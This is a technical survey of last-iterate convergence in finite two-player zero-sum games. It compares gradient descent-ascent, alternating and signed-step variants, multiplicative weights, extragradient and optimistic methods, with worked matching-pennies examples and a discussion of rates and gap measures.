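# Last-Iterate Convergence of Gradient, Extragradient and Optimistic Learning in Finite Games

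## What it means for play to converge

A finite game consists of some players, a finite list of actions for each, and a table that gives every player's loss for every combination of actions. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can adjust their strategy by a simple numerical rule, such as moving probability away from actions that currently do badly. The classic result about where such learning leads is for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The average of the strategies that competent learners play approaches an equilibrium, but the strategies they play from round to round may never settle.

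Last-iterate convergence means that the players' strategies themselves settle, not just their averages. Attention has shifted from averages to the last iterate in recent years, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), which also describes the best attainable rate as not yet fully understood, even for two-player zero-sum games. Much of the practical interest comes from self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy among the successes of self-play, along with the more recent training of language models on human preferences.

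### Strategies, losses and equilibrium

A player can randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the player's actions. The set of these distributions is a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. A profile consists of one strategy for each player.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the row player chooses a strategy x and the column player a strategy y. The matrix A gives the row player's loss for each pair of actions, so the expected loss is x'Ay, where x' is the transpose of x. The row player tries to minimize this loss, and the column player tries to maximize it. The game is also called a bilinear zero-sum game because x'Ay is linear in each of x and y.

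Matching pennies is the smallest game with this problem. Each player shows heads or tails. The row player loses 1 if the coins match and wins 1 if they differ, so A has rows (1, -1) and (-1, 1). If the row player shows heads with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's expected loss is (2p - 1)(2q - 1).

A player's payoff gradient is the vector of expected losses of its actions, given what the others play. For the row player this is Ay, and for the column player it is -A'x. If p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the row player's gradient is (0.2, -0.2), so heads loses 0.2 on average and tails wins 0.2. The column player's gradient is (-0.4, 0.4), which favours heads. A gradient rule multiplies these numbers by a step size, eta, and uses the result to shift the row player's strategy towards tails and the column player's towards heads. Such learning is uncoupled if each player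 works only from its own observations, without knowing the others' losses or communicating with them.

Stacking the gradients of all players gives the game operator F. For two players in a zero-sum game, with z = (x, y),

F(z) = (Ay, -A'x).

A Nash equilibrium is a profile z* from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has at least one. In matching pennies it is p = q = 1/2 and nothing else. In terms of F, z* is an equilibrium exactly when

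F(z*)'(z - z*) ≥ 0 for every profile z.

The left side adds up, over the players, how much each one's loss would rise if it moved from its part of z* to its part of z while the others stayed put. If no player can gain by moving alone, every term is at least 0, and so is the sum. Conversely, the inequality also covers every z that differs from z* in only one player's strategy, so if it holds, no player can gain by moving alone. A condition of this form is called a variational inequality. In *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) use it to treat matrix games as one case of a much wider class of problems.

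Most convergence theorems assume that the game is monotone:

(F(z) - F(w))'(z - w) ≥ 0 for all profiles z and w.

*Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis, 2020) takes this definition from a 1965 paper by Rosen. Every two-player zero-sum matrix game satisfies it with equality. If dx and dy are the differences between the two profiles, the row player contributes dx'A dy and the column player contributes -dy'A'dx, and the two terms cancel. In a strongly monotone game, the product is at least a positive multiple of the squared distance between z and w, which pulls play towards the equilibrium. Plain gradient play tends to circle in a matrix game because this pull is missing.

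Monotone games can have more than two players. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games* (2023) includes zero-sum polymatrix games, in which each player plays a two-player game against each neighbour in a network and all losses sum to zero. Many ordinary games are not monotone. For example, if both players in matching pennies want the coins to match, comparing "both heads" with "both tails" gives a product of -8, so the theorems for monotone games do not apply.

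### Measuring how far a profile is from equilibrium

The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game it is

gap(x, y) = max over y' of x'Ay' - min over x' of x''Ay,

where y' and x' here stand for the deviations. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium.

At p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the row player's expected loss is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the row player switched to always showing tails, they would win 0.2 on average, a gain of 0.28. If the column player instead switched to always showing heads, they would win 0.4 on average rather than 0.08, a gain of 0.32. The gap is the sum of these gains, 0.6. In matching pennies, the gap is |2p - 1| + |2q - 1|, which reaches its maximum of 2 when each player always shows one side.

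With more than two players, the same sum is usually called the total gap. Some papers instead define a gap as the largest value of F(z)'(z - w) over all profiles w. The two are equal in a finite game because each player's loss is linear in its own strategy. They can differ in games with curved losses, so a rate for one does not automatically hold for the other.

### Regret and the four iterates

After T rounds, the row player's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single strategy that would have done best against the column player's actual sequence of plays. Under a no-regret rule, regret grows more slowly than T whatever the opponent does. Some rules guarantee that it grows no faster than the square root of T, which is the best possible rate against an adversarial opponent.

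Regret is linked to equilibrium because, in a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' regrets sum to T times the duality gap of their average profile. The row player's total loss appears with a plus sign in its own regret and a minus sign in the column player's, so it cancels when the regrets are added. Cai, Luo and colleagues prove the same identity for zero-sum polymatrix games. If each player's regret grows like √T, the gap of the average profile therefore shrinks like 1/√T. This argument does not cover the profile played at round T.

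Four different quantities appear in claims of convergence, all measured by the gap after T rounds:

- **Last iterate:** the gap of the profile played in round T.
- **Average iterate:** the gap of the mean of all profiles so far.
- **Best iterate:** the smallest gap of any profile so far.
- **Random iterate:** the expected gap of a profile drawn at random from those so far, which is the mean of their gaps.

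Suppose a run has a gap of 0.01 for 99 rounds and a gap of 1 in round 100. Its best iterate has a gap of 0.01, a random iterate has an expected gap of about 0.02, and the last iterate has a gap of 1. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) orders these three guarantees from strongest to weakest as last, random, best, and shows that they differ for some rules. A guarantee for the average of the iterates is weaker than one for the random iterate, because the gap of a two-player zero-sum game is a convex function, so the gap of the mean is at most the mean of the gaps and can be far smaller.

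In matching pennies, play can follow a four-round cycle in which the players take turns moving, the row player to avoid a match and the column player to restore it.

| Round | Row player's chance of heads | Column player's chance of heads | Row player's expected loss | Gap of the profile played | Gap of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | -0.36 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
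| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | -0.36 | 1.2 | 0 |

After round 4, each player has shown heads half the time on average, which is the equilibrium. Both regrets are zero. The row player's losses sum to zero, and no fixed strategy would have done better against an opponent who averages one half. Yet every profile played had a gap of 1.2. A column player who knew the row player's current strategy could win 0.6 in each round, compared with 0 at equilibrium. If the cycle keeps repeating, the gap stays at 1.2 for the last, best and random iterates, while the gap of the average returns to zero every fourth round.

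A strict, or any-time, last-iterate bound holds in every round T, without the players knowing in advance when they will stop. Some papers prove a weaker version that holds only for a final round fixed beforehand. Cai, Luo and colleagues point out that this version has a trivial solution, in which players run any no-regret rule for T - 1 rounds and then play the average of their strategies in round T. An any-time bound also limits the players' total loss during play. If the gap in round t is at most 1/t, the gaps over T rounds add up to only about log T.

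### Why the strategy played today matters

The average iterate is good enough for finding an equilibrium of a matrix game that fits in memory, and linear programming can find one without any learning. Last-iterate convergence matters when the average is unavailable or irrelevant.

Averaging is difficult mainly in large games, where a neural network represents the strategy. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, describe such networks as inherently difficult to average over time. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their strategies, because the output is not linear in the weights. A player can instead store every past network and draw one at random before each game. An opponent who cannot see the draw then faces the average strategy, while one who can see it faces something closer to the random iterate.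 The drawback is the storage required. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives a self-play guarantee of this kind, which also requires keeping a sequence of past policies. A player can also train a second network to imitate the average, but Perolat and colleagues note that one such method, Neural Fictitious Self-Play, maintained two data sets of 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game.

The same problem arises for language models. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, treat fitting a model to human preferences as a zero-sum game between two policies, each trying to produce the response people prefer. They argue that deploying a time-averaged policy would require enormous storage and computation, so the final policy must itself be close to equilibrium. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement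 Learning, Games and Control* (2023) calls averaging neural networks intractable. That is too strong if storing and sampling old networks counts as averaging, but averaging is still impractical.

The other argument is about behaviour. Firms that adjust prices, or bidders who adjust bids, receive the outcome of their current actions, and none of them plays the average. If the learning rule is meant to model such players, only the sequence of actual profiles describes how the system evolves, as Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng stress. Golowich and colleagues add the economic objection that averages give new information less and less weight over time, which is an odd way for a player to behave.

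The guarantee for averages also relies on an identity between regret and the average's gap, which needs losses that are linear or at least suitably convex. When two neural networks train against each other, the loss is neither linear nor suitably convex in their weights, so the guarantee does not hold for averaged weights. Last-iterate theorems for matrix games do not cover that case either, but they do concern the last iterate, which is what people actually use.

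### What a stated rate depends on

A uniform convergence rate holds with the same constants for all games of a given size and payoff range. An instance-dependent rate has constants that depend on the particular game and can be arbitrarily bad. Instance-dependent rates often look more impressive because many are linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Suppose that after T rounds one rule has an error bound of (1 - c)^T and another has a bound of 1 over the square root of T. If c is one in a million, the linear bound is still 0.99 after 10,000 rounds, while the other is 0.01. After ten million rounds the linear bound is smaller, at about 0.00005 against 0.0003. Which bound is better depends on the length of the run and on c, which is rarely known beforehand.

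Linear rates may also start late. Chen and colleagues prove one for optimistic multiplicative weights in preference games that have an equilibrium using every action, but only after a burn-in period. Their bound on that period typically grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the equilibrium the play approaches. Halve that probability and the bound is 64 times as long. (Some papers call instance-dependent rates "universal", which invites exactly the wrong reading.)

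**Gradient or bandit feedback.** Under gradient feedback, a player sees the expected loss of every action, including those it did not take. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the action it took, often with noise. At q = 0.6 in matching pennies, gradient feedback gives the row player the loss vector (0.2, -0.2). Under bandit feedback, a row player who shows heads sees only a loss of 1 or -1. It takes about 24 such rounds for the standard error of the average loss to fall to 0.2, the size of the expected loss itself, and by then the column player has probably changed strategy. Convergence rates are therefore much slower under bandit feedback. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an intermediate case in which players also see which action the opponent took, as a firm sees a competitor's price.

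The gap measures what players could gain by deviating. Other results use one of two measures of how far the players' probabilities are from those of an equilibrium z* = (x*, y*). Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, added over the two players. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over actions of x*(i) log(x*(i)/x(i)), plus the same sum for y. It is infinite if a player gives zero probability to an action that the equilibrium uses.

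Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow*, set out how the three relate. With a_max the largest absolute entry of A,

gap ≤ 2 · a_max · TV, and TV² ≤ KL.

The first inequality holds because a shift in probability can change an expected loss by no more than the amount shifted times the size of the payoffs. The second follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound in information theory. At p = 0.7 and q = 0.6 in matching pennies, TV is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and KL is about 0.108. The gap of 0.6 equals its bound, and TV² is 0.09, which is below KL.

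So a small KL divergence forces a small TV, which forces a small gap. In the other direction, no fixed multiple of the gap bounds TV or KL for every game. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) uses a game with rows (1/2 + δ, 1/2) and (0, 1), where δ is a small positive number. At δ = 0.01, its only equilibrium has the row player choosing the first action about 99% of the time and the column player splitting almost evenly. If the row player instead always takes the first action and the column player always takes the second, the gap is only 0.01, because that is the most they could gain in total by deviating individually. Yet TV from the equilibrium is about 0.505, and KL is infinite.

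In any single matrix game, the gap is piecewise linear and grows at least in proportion to the distance from the set of equilibria, so the distance goes to zero whenever the gap does. But the constant of proportion depends on the game, and in this example it shrinks with δ. A rate in gap that holds uniformly across games therefore need not give a uniform rate in distance. Lazarsfeld and colleagues give an example for optimistic multiplicative weights started from equal probabilities. In two-by-two games with an equilibrium that uses every action, its best iterate reaches a gap of order √(log T / T), yet for every T there is such a game in which TV stays at 1/3 or more in all rounds up to T.

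The best measure depends on how it will be used. The gap is the right measure of how much an opponent could exploit a strategy, but interpreting it requires knowing the payoff scale, because multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the gap by ten. A small gap may not help much in predicting how often players will take each action.

### The order of choices

Someone who has to pick a learning rule will meet the decisions in roughly this order.

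1. **The update rule.** Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) steps along the current gradient and projects back onto the simplex. Extragradient (EG) takes a trial step first and uses the gradient found there. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) gets a similar effect by reusing the previous gradient.
2. **The step size.** Too large a step can ruin a rule that otherwise converges, and the safe range depends on the size of the payoffs.
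3. **The geometry.** Projection treats probabilities as ordinary coordinates. The multiplicative weights update (MWU) rescales them exponentially by loss, and its optimistic version is OMWU. Both belong to the family called follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), which responds to the sum of all past losses under a regularizer, a convex function that sets the geometry.
4. **Regularization.** Adding a penalty to the game itself can make play settle, at the price of moving the equilibrium unless the penalty fades or its reference point follows the play.
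5. **The feedback.** Noise or bandit feedback may require smaller steps, deliberate exploration or a different rule altogether.
6. **The type of game.** Additional players, or losses that do not sum to zero, can remove the monotonicity on which the earlier choices relied.

The last two are usually facts about the situation rather than choices, so it pays to know them before settling the first four.

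## The plain gradient rule: when it cycles, escapes or settles

GDA is the natural first choice because it needs only one gradient per player and one step per round. But in a matrix game whose equilibrium mixes actions, the strategies it produces do not settle. The simplest example is a game in which one player picks any number x to minimize xy and the other picks any number y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.

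The xy game is matching pennies without the limits on probabilities. If x = 2p - 1 and y = 2q - 1, the row player's expected loss (2p - 1)(2q - 1) becomes xy. A GDA step of size eta in matching pennies moves x and y exactly as a step of size 2·eta does in the xy game, until a player reaches a pure strategy. *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent* (Xue and Bailey, 2026) gives the general version, in which play on the simplex behaves like play in an unconstrained game of this kind once the set of actions in use stops changing.

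### Circles and spirals

The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players adjust continuously, x changes at rate -y and y changes at rate x, so

d(x² + y²)/dt = -2xy + 2xy = 0.

The distance from equilibrium never changes, and play goes round a circle forever.

Real players move in steps. If both move at once, the new values are x - eta·y and y + eta·x. Squaring and adding them gives

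(x - eta·y)² + (y + eta·x)² = (1 + eta²)(x² + y²).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + eta²). Each step moves along a tangent to the circle, so it ends outside the circle. At eta = 0.1 the distance grows by 0.5% per round, but after 1,000 rounds it is 145 times as large.

Smaller steps slow the escape without reversing it. The table shows the distance from equilibrium for play that starts at distance 1.

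| Step size in round t | After 1,000 rounds | After 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 145 | about 10^216 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 148 |
| 1/√t | 31.6 | 316 |
| 1/t | 1.92 | 1.92 |

With steps of 1/t, the distance never falls, but it stays bounded and levels off at almost twice its starting value. Play keeps circling at that distance because the steps add up to infinity.

Giving the players different step sizes does not help either. If x moves with step a and y with step b, one round multiplies the area of any set of starting points by 1 + ab. With positive steps the area grows, so the set cannot shrink onto the equilibrium. Shugart and Altschuler (2025) prove in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that GDA fails to converge on every unconstrained bilinear problem whenever its step sizes are never negative, always equal for both players, or constant over time.

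Play on the simplex cannot escape to infinity, but the boundary does not make it settle. In matching pennies, projection changes a step only when the step would take a player past a pure strategy. That player's x or y is then 1 or -1, so the distance from equilibrium is at least 1. If both players use the same step sizes, the distance grows in all other rounds, so it never falls below the smaller of its starting value and 1. The gap |x| + |y| is at least the distance. Starting from p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, where x = 0.4 and y = 0.2, the gap is never below 0.447.

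### Recurrence in continuous time

The circle in the xy game is a special case of a more general result. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies FTRL in continuous time, which includes continuous versions of gradient play and MWU. It proves that play is Poincaré recurrent in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, meaning one that uses every action. Poincaré recurrence means that from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The players may use different regularizers, and the result also holds for zero-sum polymatrix games with an interior equilibrium.

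The proof tracks the differences between the total payoffs each player's actions have accumulated. A player's current payoffs depend on its opponents' strategies and not on its own, so the flow of these differences preserves volume, and a region of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. A second quantity, built from the regularizers and the equilibrium, stays constant and keeps the differences bounded. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, when a flow preserves volume and its paths are bounded, almost every path keeps returning close to its starting point.

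For MWU, the constant quantity is the KL divergence from the equilibrium, up to an additive constant. In matching pennies, this means p(1 - p)q(1 - q) never changes. If play starts at p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, it stays at 0.0504. When p passes through 0.5, q must be 0.28 or 0.72, and the gap is 0.44. When p = q, both are about 0.34 or 0.66, and the gap is 0.64. The gap keeps moving between 0.44 and 0.64 forever.

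Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that when a game has no interior equilibrium, play approaches the part of the strategy space spanned by the actions used in the equilibrium with the largest support. If the row player in matching pennies had a third action that always lost 2, the probability of playing it would go to zero while the probabilities of the other two kept cycling. Play is certain to converge to a point if the game's only equilibrium is pure.

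None of this shows up in the regret. In continuous time, each player's average regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t, whatever the other players do. The strategies still cycle, even though this is faster than the 1/√T rate possible against an adversary in discrete time.

### Multiplicative weights drift to the boundary

Discrete MWU spirals outwards for the same reason as discrete GDA. For example, in one round of matching pennies from p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, with eta = 0.1, the row player multiplies its weight on heads by exp(-0.02) and its weight on tails by exp(0.02), while the column player multiplies its weights by exp(0.04) and exp(-0.04). The row player's probability of heads moves towards one half, to about 0.692, while the column player's moves away from it, to about 0.619. The KL divergence from equilibrium rises from 0.1076 to 0.1085, whereas in continuous time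 it would stay the same.

Bailey and Piliouras proved the general result in a 2018 paper on MWU in zero-sum games. As they restate it in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019), play under any fixed-step FTRL rule moves away from interior equilibria and comes arbitrarily close to the boundary of the simplex infinitely often. It need not converge to a point on the boundary. In matching pennies, for example, no pure profile is an equilibrium, so one player always has a reason to switch. The result is also consistent with convergence in games whose only equilibrium is pure, because that equilibrium lies on the boundary.

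Some games other than matrix games also have a quantity that stays constant in continuous time but grows in discrete time. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, find this in games where each player's parameters pass through a smooth function before they enter a matrix game.

### Good averages from play that never settles

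Gradient play with a fixed step can have vanishing average regret even though it spirals to the boundary. Bailey and Piliouras proved that, for any fixed step, its regret is of order √T in two-by-two zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium that uses every action. The standard regret bound for FTRL with a fixed step is weaker. It is of order eta·T, so it does not guarantee that average regret vanishes.

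In the FTRL form of gradient play, each player projects the running total of its payoffs onto the simplex. GDA projects the current strategy instead, so it discards any part of a step that goes outside the simplex. In the FTRL form, the total keeps growing while the player stays at a pure strategy, and it must shrink again before the player can leave.

The proof follows the two players' totals as they go round the equilibrium.

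1. Each lap takes the totals further out by roughly a constant amount.
2. The time a lap takes is proportional to how far out they are, so the first k laps take about k² rounds. T rounds therefore contain about √T laps.
3. In most rounds of a lap, neither player's strategy changes. The regret grows by at most a constant per lap, because it can grow only in the few rounds in which a strategy changes.

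The gap of the average profile therefore falls like 1/√T, but the same paper proves that after some round at least one player always uses a pure strategy. In matching pennies, the gap of the profile played is then at least 1 in every round. A plot of the average alone cannot show whether play has settled.

In larger games, even the average may fail to converge. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, saw this when they ran simultaneous GDA with a fixed step of 0.01 for a million rounds on random games with between 10 × 20 and 60 × 120 actions. Their result does not contradict the two-by-two theorem, because the games were larger and the rule was the GDA form.

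### Taking turns

The players can also move one after the other, so that the second player responds to the first player's new strategy. In the xy game this alternating GDA is

x_new = x - eta·y, then y_new = y + eta·x_new.

The only change is that x_new replaces x in the second step, but this is enough to stop the spiral. Substituting the two updates shows that

x² + y² - eta·xy

has the same value after the round as before it. For eta below 2, the points with a given value form an ellipse, so play can neither run away nor reach the equilibrium at its centre. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with eta = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026 forever. Under simultaneous GDA it would be 145 after 1,000 rounds.

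*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves this for unconstrained bilinear games of any size. Play stays bounded if eta is below 2 divided by the spectral norm of A, which is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Play is also recurrent, for the same two reasons as in continuous time. A player who uses the rule has bounded regret whatever the opponent does. The regret relative to any fixed strategy x is at most the squared distance between x and the player's starting point, divided by eta. This regret counts each opponent strategy twice, because the player faces it once before moving and once after.

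On the simplex, play can also hit the boundary. In rock-paper-scissors, Nan and colleagues observed that play at first kept hitting the boundary and returning to the interior, and each hit reduced a quantity similar to x² + y² - eta·xy. Eventually play cycled inside the boundary without touching it, and after that the gap of the average fell like 1/T. They proved a 1/T rate for the average in every game with an interior equilibrium, if the step is small enough. For other games, they could prove it only for play that starts close to an equilibrium.

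Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, removed both restrictions with a proof that they checked by computer. For every finite two-player zero-sum matrix game, every starting point and every T,

gap of the average ≤ 15/(2·eta·T), provided eta ≤ delta/(2√2·L).

L is an upper bound on the spectral norm of A. The constant delta is computed from one particular equilibrium. It is the smallest number among the probabilities of the actions the equilibrium uses and, for each action it does not use, the payoff a player would lose by switching to that action, divided by L.

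The rate therefore depends on the particular game, even though the theorem covers every game. If L = 1 and delta = 0.001, the largest permitted step is about 0.00035, and the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about 2.1 million rounds. Delta is also unknown to a user who does not know the equilibrium. The earlier paper offers a step-size rule that avoids this problem, but only for games with an interior equilibrium.

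The last iterate does not converge at the average's rate. In the 2026 paper's example, matching pennies starts at p = 3/4 and q = 1/2, so x = 1/2 and y = 0. For any eta up to 1/2, neither player's probability reaches 0 or 1, and x² + y² - 2·eta·xy stays at 1/4. The square of the gap, (|x| + |y|)², is at least this large, so the gap is at least 1/2 in every round. But the gap of the average is at most 5/(4·eta·T), which is 0.0125 after 1,000 rounds with eta = 0.1. For any larger fixed eta, the last iterate's gap in this example also stays above some positive number.

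Taking turns is therefore a good choice if the average is what matters, and it adds no computation per round. It requires players to observe each other's moves in order, which is easy in self-play but not in a market where everyone sets prices at once.

### The implicit midpoint method

Alternation keeps the distance from equilibrium almost constant. Xue and Bailey proposed a rule that keeps it exactly constant for any step size. Each player moves along the average of its gradients at the old and new profiles. Because the update depends on the new profile, finding that profile requires solving a linear system.

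In the xy game, the solution is a rotation about the equilibrium by an angle of 2·arctan(eta/2). This angle is 5.7 degrees per round at eta = 0.1 and 177.7 degrees at eta = 100. At eta = 100, two consecutive points therefore lie on nearly opposite sides of the equilibrium, and their midpoint is only 2% as far from it as either point. In general, the average over T rounds has an error of order 1/(eta·T) + 1/T, however large eta is.

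The new method thus removes the stability limit on the step size and improves the average, but its last iterate stays at its starting distance forever. In experiments on games with 20 variables per player, the mean error of the average after 1,000 rounds was 0.020, against 0.065 for alternating GDA and 0.239 for the optimistic rule. This comparison measures only the average, so it leaves out the main advantage of optimistic play, which is that its last iterate converges.

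The theorems are also limited to unconstrained bilinear games, whose equilibria a linear solver can find directly. Each player's update uses the inverse of a matrix built from A, so the player needs more information than the gradients it observes. On the simplex, the rule would have to recompute this inverse whenever the set of actions in use changed. Xue and Bailey therefore suggest starting with another rule and switching to this one once that set has stabilized.

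In the xy game, whether play converges depends on where the update evaluates the gradient. Using the gradient at the old profile multiplies the distance to equilibrium by √(1 + eta²) at each step. The midpoint rule, which averages the old and new gradients, keeps the distance constant. Using only the gradient at the new profile divides the distance by √(1 + eta²), so play spirals inwards. EG and OGDA approximate this last rule without solving for the new profile.

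### When plain GDA does settle

Simultaneous GDA can settle if the game itself pulls play inwards. Suppose each player in the xy game also pays a cost for moving away from zero, so that the function becomes

xy + (mu/2)x² - (mu/2)y², with mu > 0.

The equilibrium is still x = y = 0, and the game is now strongly monotone. One round of simultaneous GDA gives

x_new = (1 - eta·mu)x - eta·y,
y_new = (1 - eta·mu)y + eta·x.

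Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel again, and the squared distance is multiplied by

(1 - eta·mu)² + eta² = 1 - 2·eta·mu + eta²(1 + mu²).

This is less than 1 exactly when

eta < 2mu/(1 + mu²).

The inward pull is proportional to eta and the outward drift to eta², so GDA converges when the steps are small enough. With mu = 0.1, eta must be below about 0.198. After 1,000 rounds, the distance from the equilibrium has shrunk to 0.7% of its starting value at eta = 0.1, but has grown to about four million times that value at eta = 0.3.

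The best step is half the limit, and it multiplies the distance by 1/√(1 + mu²) in each round. Halving the distance takes about 139 rounds when mu = 0.1, and about 13,900, a hundred times as many, when the pull is ten times weaker (mu = 0.01).

The same calculation works for any strongly monotone game. Suppose (F(z) - F(w))'(z - w) is at least mu times the squared distance between z and w, and F(z) and F(w) differ by at most L times the distance between z and w. Then each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by at most 1 - 2·eta·mu + eta²L². Projection onto the simplex never increases distances between points, so the bound still holds with projection. GDA therefore converges at a linear rate for every eta below 2mu/L², and the number of rounds needed grows like (L/mu)². Alternation reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.5, according to results surveyed by Shugart and Altschuler.

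Matrix games have no such pull. Adding a penalty creates one, but it usually also moves the equilibrium. Here the equilibrium stays in place only because the penalty is smallest exactly there. Even without strong monotonicity, GDA can converge to a pure equilibrium.

### Step sizes with a minus sign

In 2025, Shugart and Altschuler showed that changing only the step sizes can make GDA converge on the xy game. Unusually, some of the step sizes are negative, which moves a player in the direction that increases its own loss. In the first round of each pair, x uses a step size of h and y uses -h. In the second round, the signs are reversed.

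Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with h = 0.5, the first round leads to x = 1 and y = -0.5, which is further from equilibrium. The second leads to x = 0.75 and y = 0. In general, two rounds multiply both x and y by 1 - h², because the forward and backward moves cancel except for a small move, proportional to h², straight towards the equilibrium. With h = 0.1, the distance after 1,000 rounds is about 0.7% of its starting value. Each pair of rounds is equivalent to one step of ordinary gradient descent on (x² + y²)/2, so both players are in effect minimizing that function together.

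The claim comes with several conditions.

- **The steps must vary over time, differ between the players and sometimes be negative.** All three properties are necessary, even for the xy game.
- **The problems are unconstrained.** The theorems do not cover play on a simplex.
- **The last iterate converges for some problems only.** These are bilinear, quadratic and strongly convex-concave problems. For general smooth convex-concave problems, the theorem concerns the best iterate, and it needs a different, randomized schedule.

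The second condition matters most for finite games. Suppose the row player has two actions, and the first loses 1 and the second loses 0 whatever the column player does. Starting from equal probabilities with h = 0.1, the schedule for bilinear problems moves the probability of the first action from 0.5 to 0.45 and back to 0.5, forever. The row player therefore never gives up the worse action, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Ordinary GDA with the same step size would reduce that probability to 0 after ten rounds.

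Signed steps therefore let one program that controls both players solve an unconstrained problem. They are a poor model of self-interested players, because each player has to accept moves that raise its own loss and trust the other to do the same.

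## Extragradient and optimistic steps: the correction that makes play settle

Extragradient (EG) and optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) both step along an estimate of the gradient at the new profile, but they obtain that estimate differently.

### The two algorithms line by line

Let proj(v) be the point of the strategy set closest to v. Each player can compute its own part of the projection alone. From a profile z, one round of EG is:

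1. Trial step: w = proj(z - eta·F(z)).
2. Real step: z_new = proj(z - eta·F(w)).

Both steps start from z. The trial profile w only supplies a gradient, and the players then discard it.

In matching pennies at p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, with eta = 0.1, the trial step leads to p = 0.68 and q = 0.64, the same point GDA would reach. The row player's gradient there is (0.28, -0.28) instead of (0.2, -0.2), and the column player's is (-0.36, 0.36) instead of (-0.4, 0.4). Using these gradients to step from the original profile gives p = 0.672 and q = 0.636. In the coordinates x = 2p - 1 and y = 2q - 1, the squared distance from equilibrium falls from 0.2 to about 0.192, whereas GDA would raise it to 0.208.

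The duality gap nevertheless rises in this round, from 0.6 to 0.616, so a gap that rises over a few rounds does not mean the method is failing. In *Classic but Everlasting*, Chen and Yu (2025) therefore track a different quantity in their proofs.

OGDA keeps two profiles. The players play w_t in round t and keep z_t in memory. They start with w_1 = z_1, and each round is:

1. Play w_t and read the gradient g_t = F(w_t).
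2. Update the memory: z_(t+1) = proj(z_t - eta·g_t).
3. Choose the next profile: w_(t+1) = proj(z_(t+1) - eta·g_t).

The third line is a trial step like EG's, except that it reuses the gradient from the round just played. If no projection changes anything, z drops out and the rule becomes

w_(t+1) = w_t - 2·eta·F(w_t) + eta·F(w_(t-1)).

Many papers state OGDA in this one-line form. On a simplex, projecting the one-line form differs from running the two-profile version, so a proof for one does not automatically cover the other.

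### Origins

Galina Korpelevich introduced EG in *Ekstragradientnyi metod dlia otyskaniia sedlovykh tochek i drugikh zadach* (1976), a Russian paper on finding saddle points, the optimization term for the equilibria of zero-sum games. She already noted there that, apart from degenerate cases, the gradient method does not converge on the payoff function of a matrix game for any step length. OGDA comes from Popov's *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points* (1980).

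Research on online learning revived the optimistic idea. *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) showed that the average strategies of two uncoupled players in a zero-sum matrix game can approach equilibrium at a rate of (log T)/T. Interest in the last iterate grew with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proved that OGDA's last iterate reaches a neighbourhood of equilibrium in unconstrained bilinear games, with a radius that depends on the step size. *Interaction Matters* (Liang and Stokes, 2018) then proved that it converges to the equilibrium itself, at a linear rate, when the game's matrix is square and has full rank.

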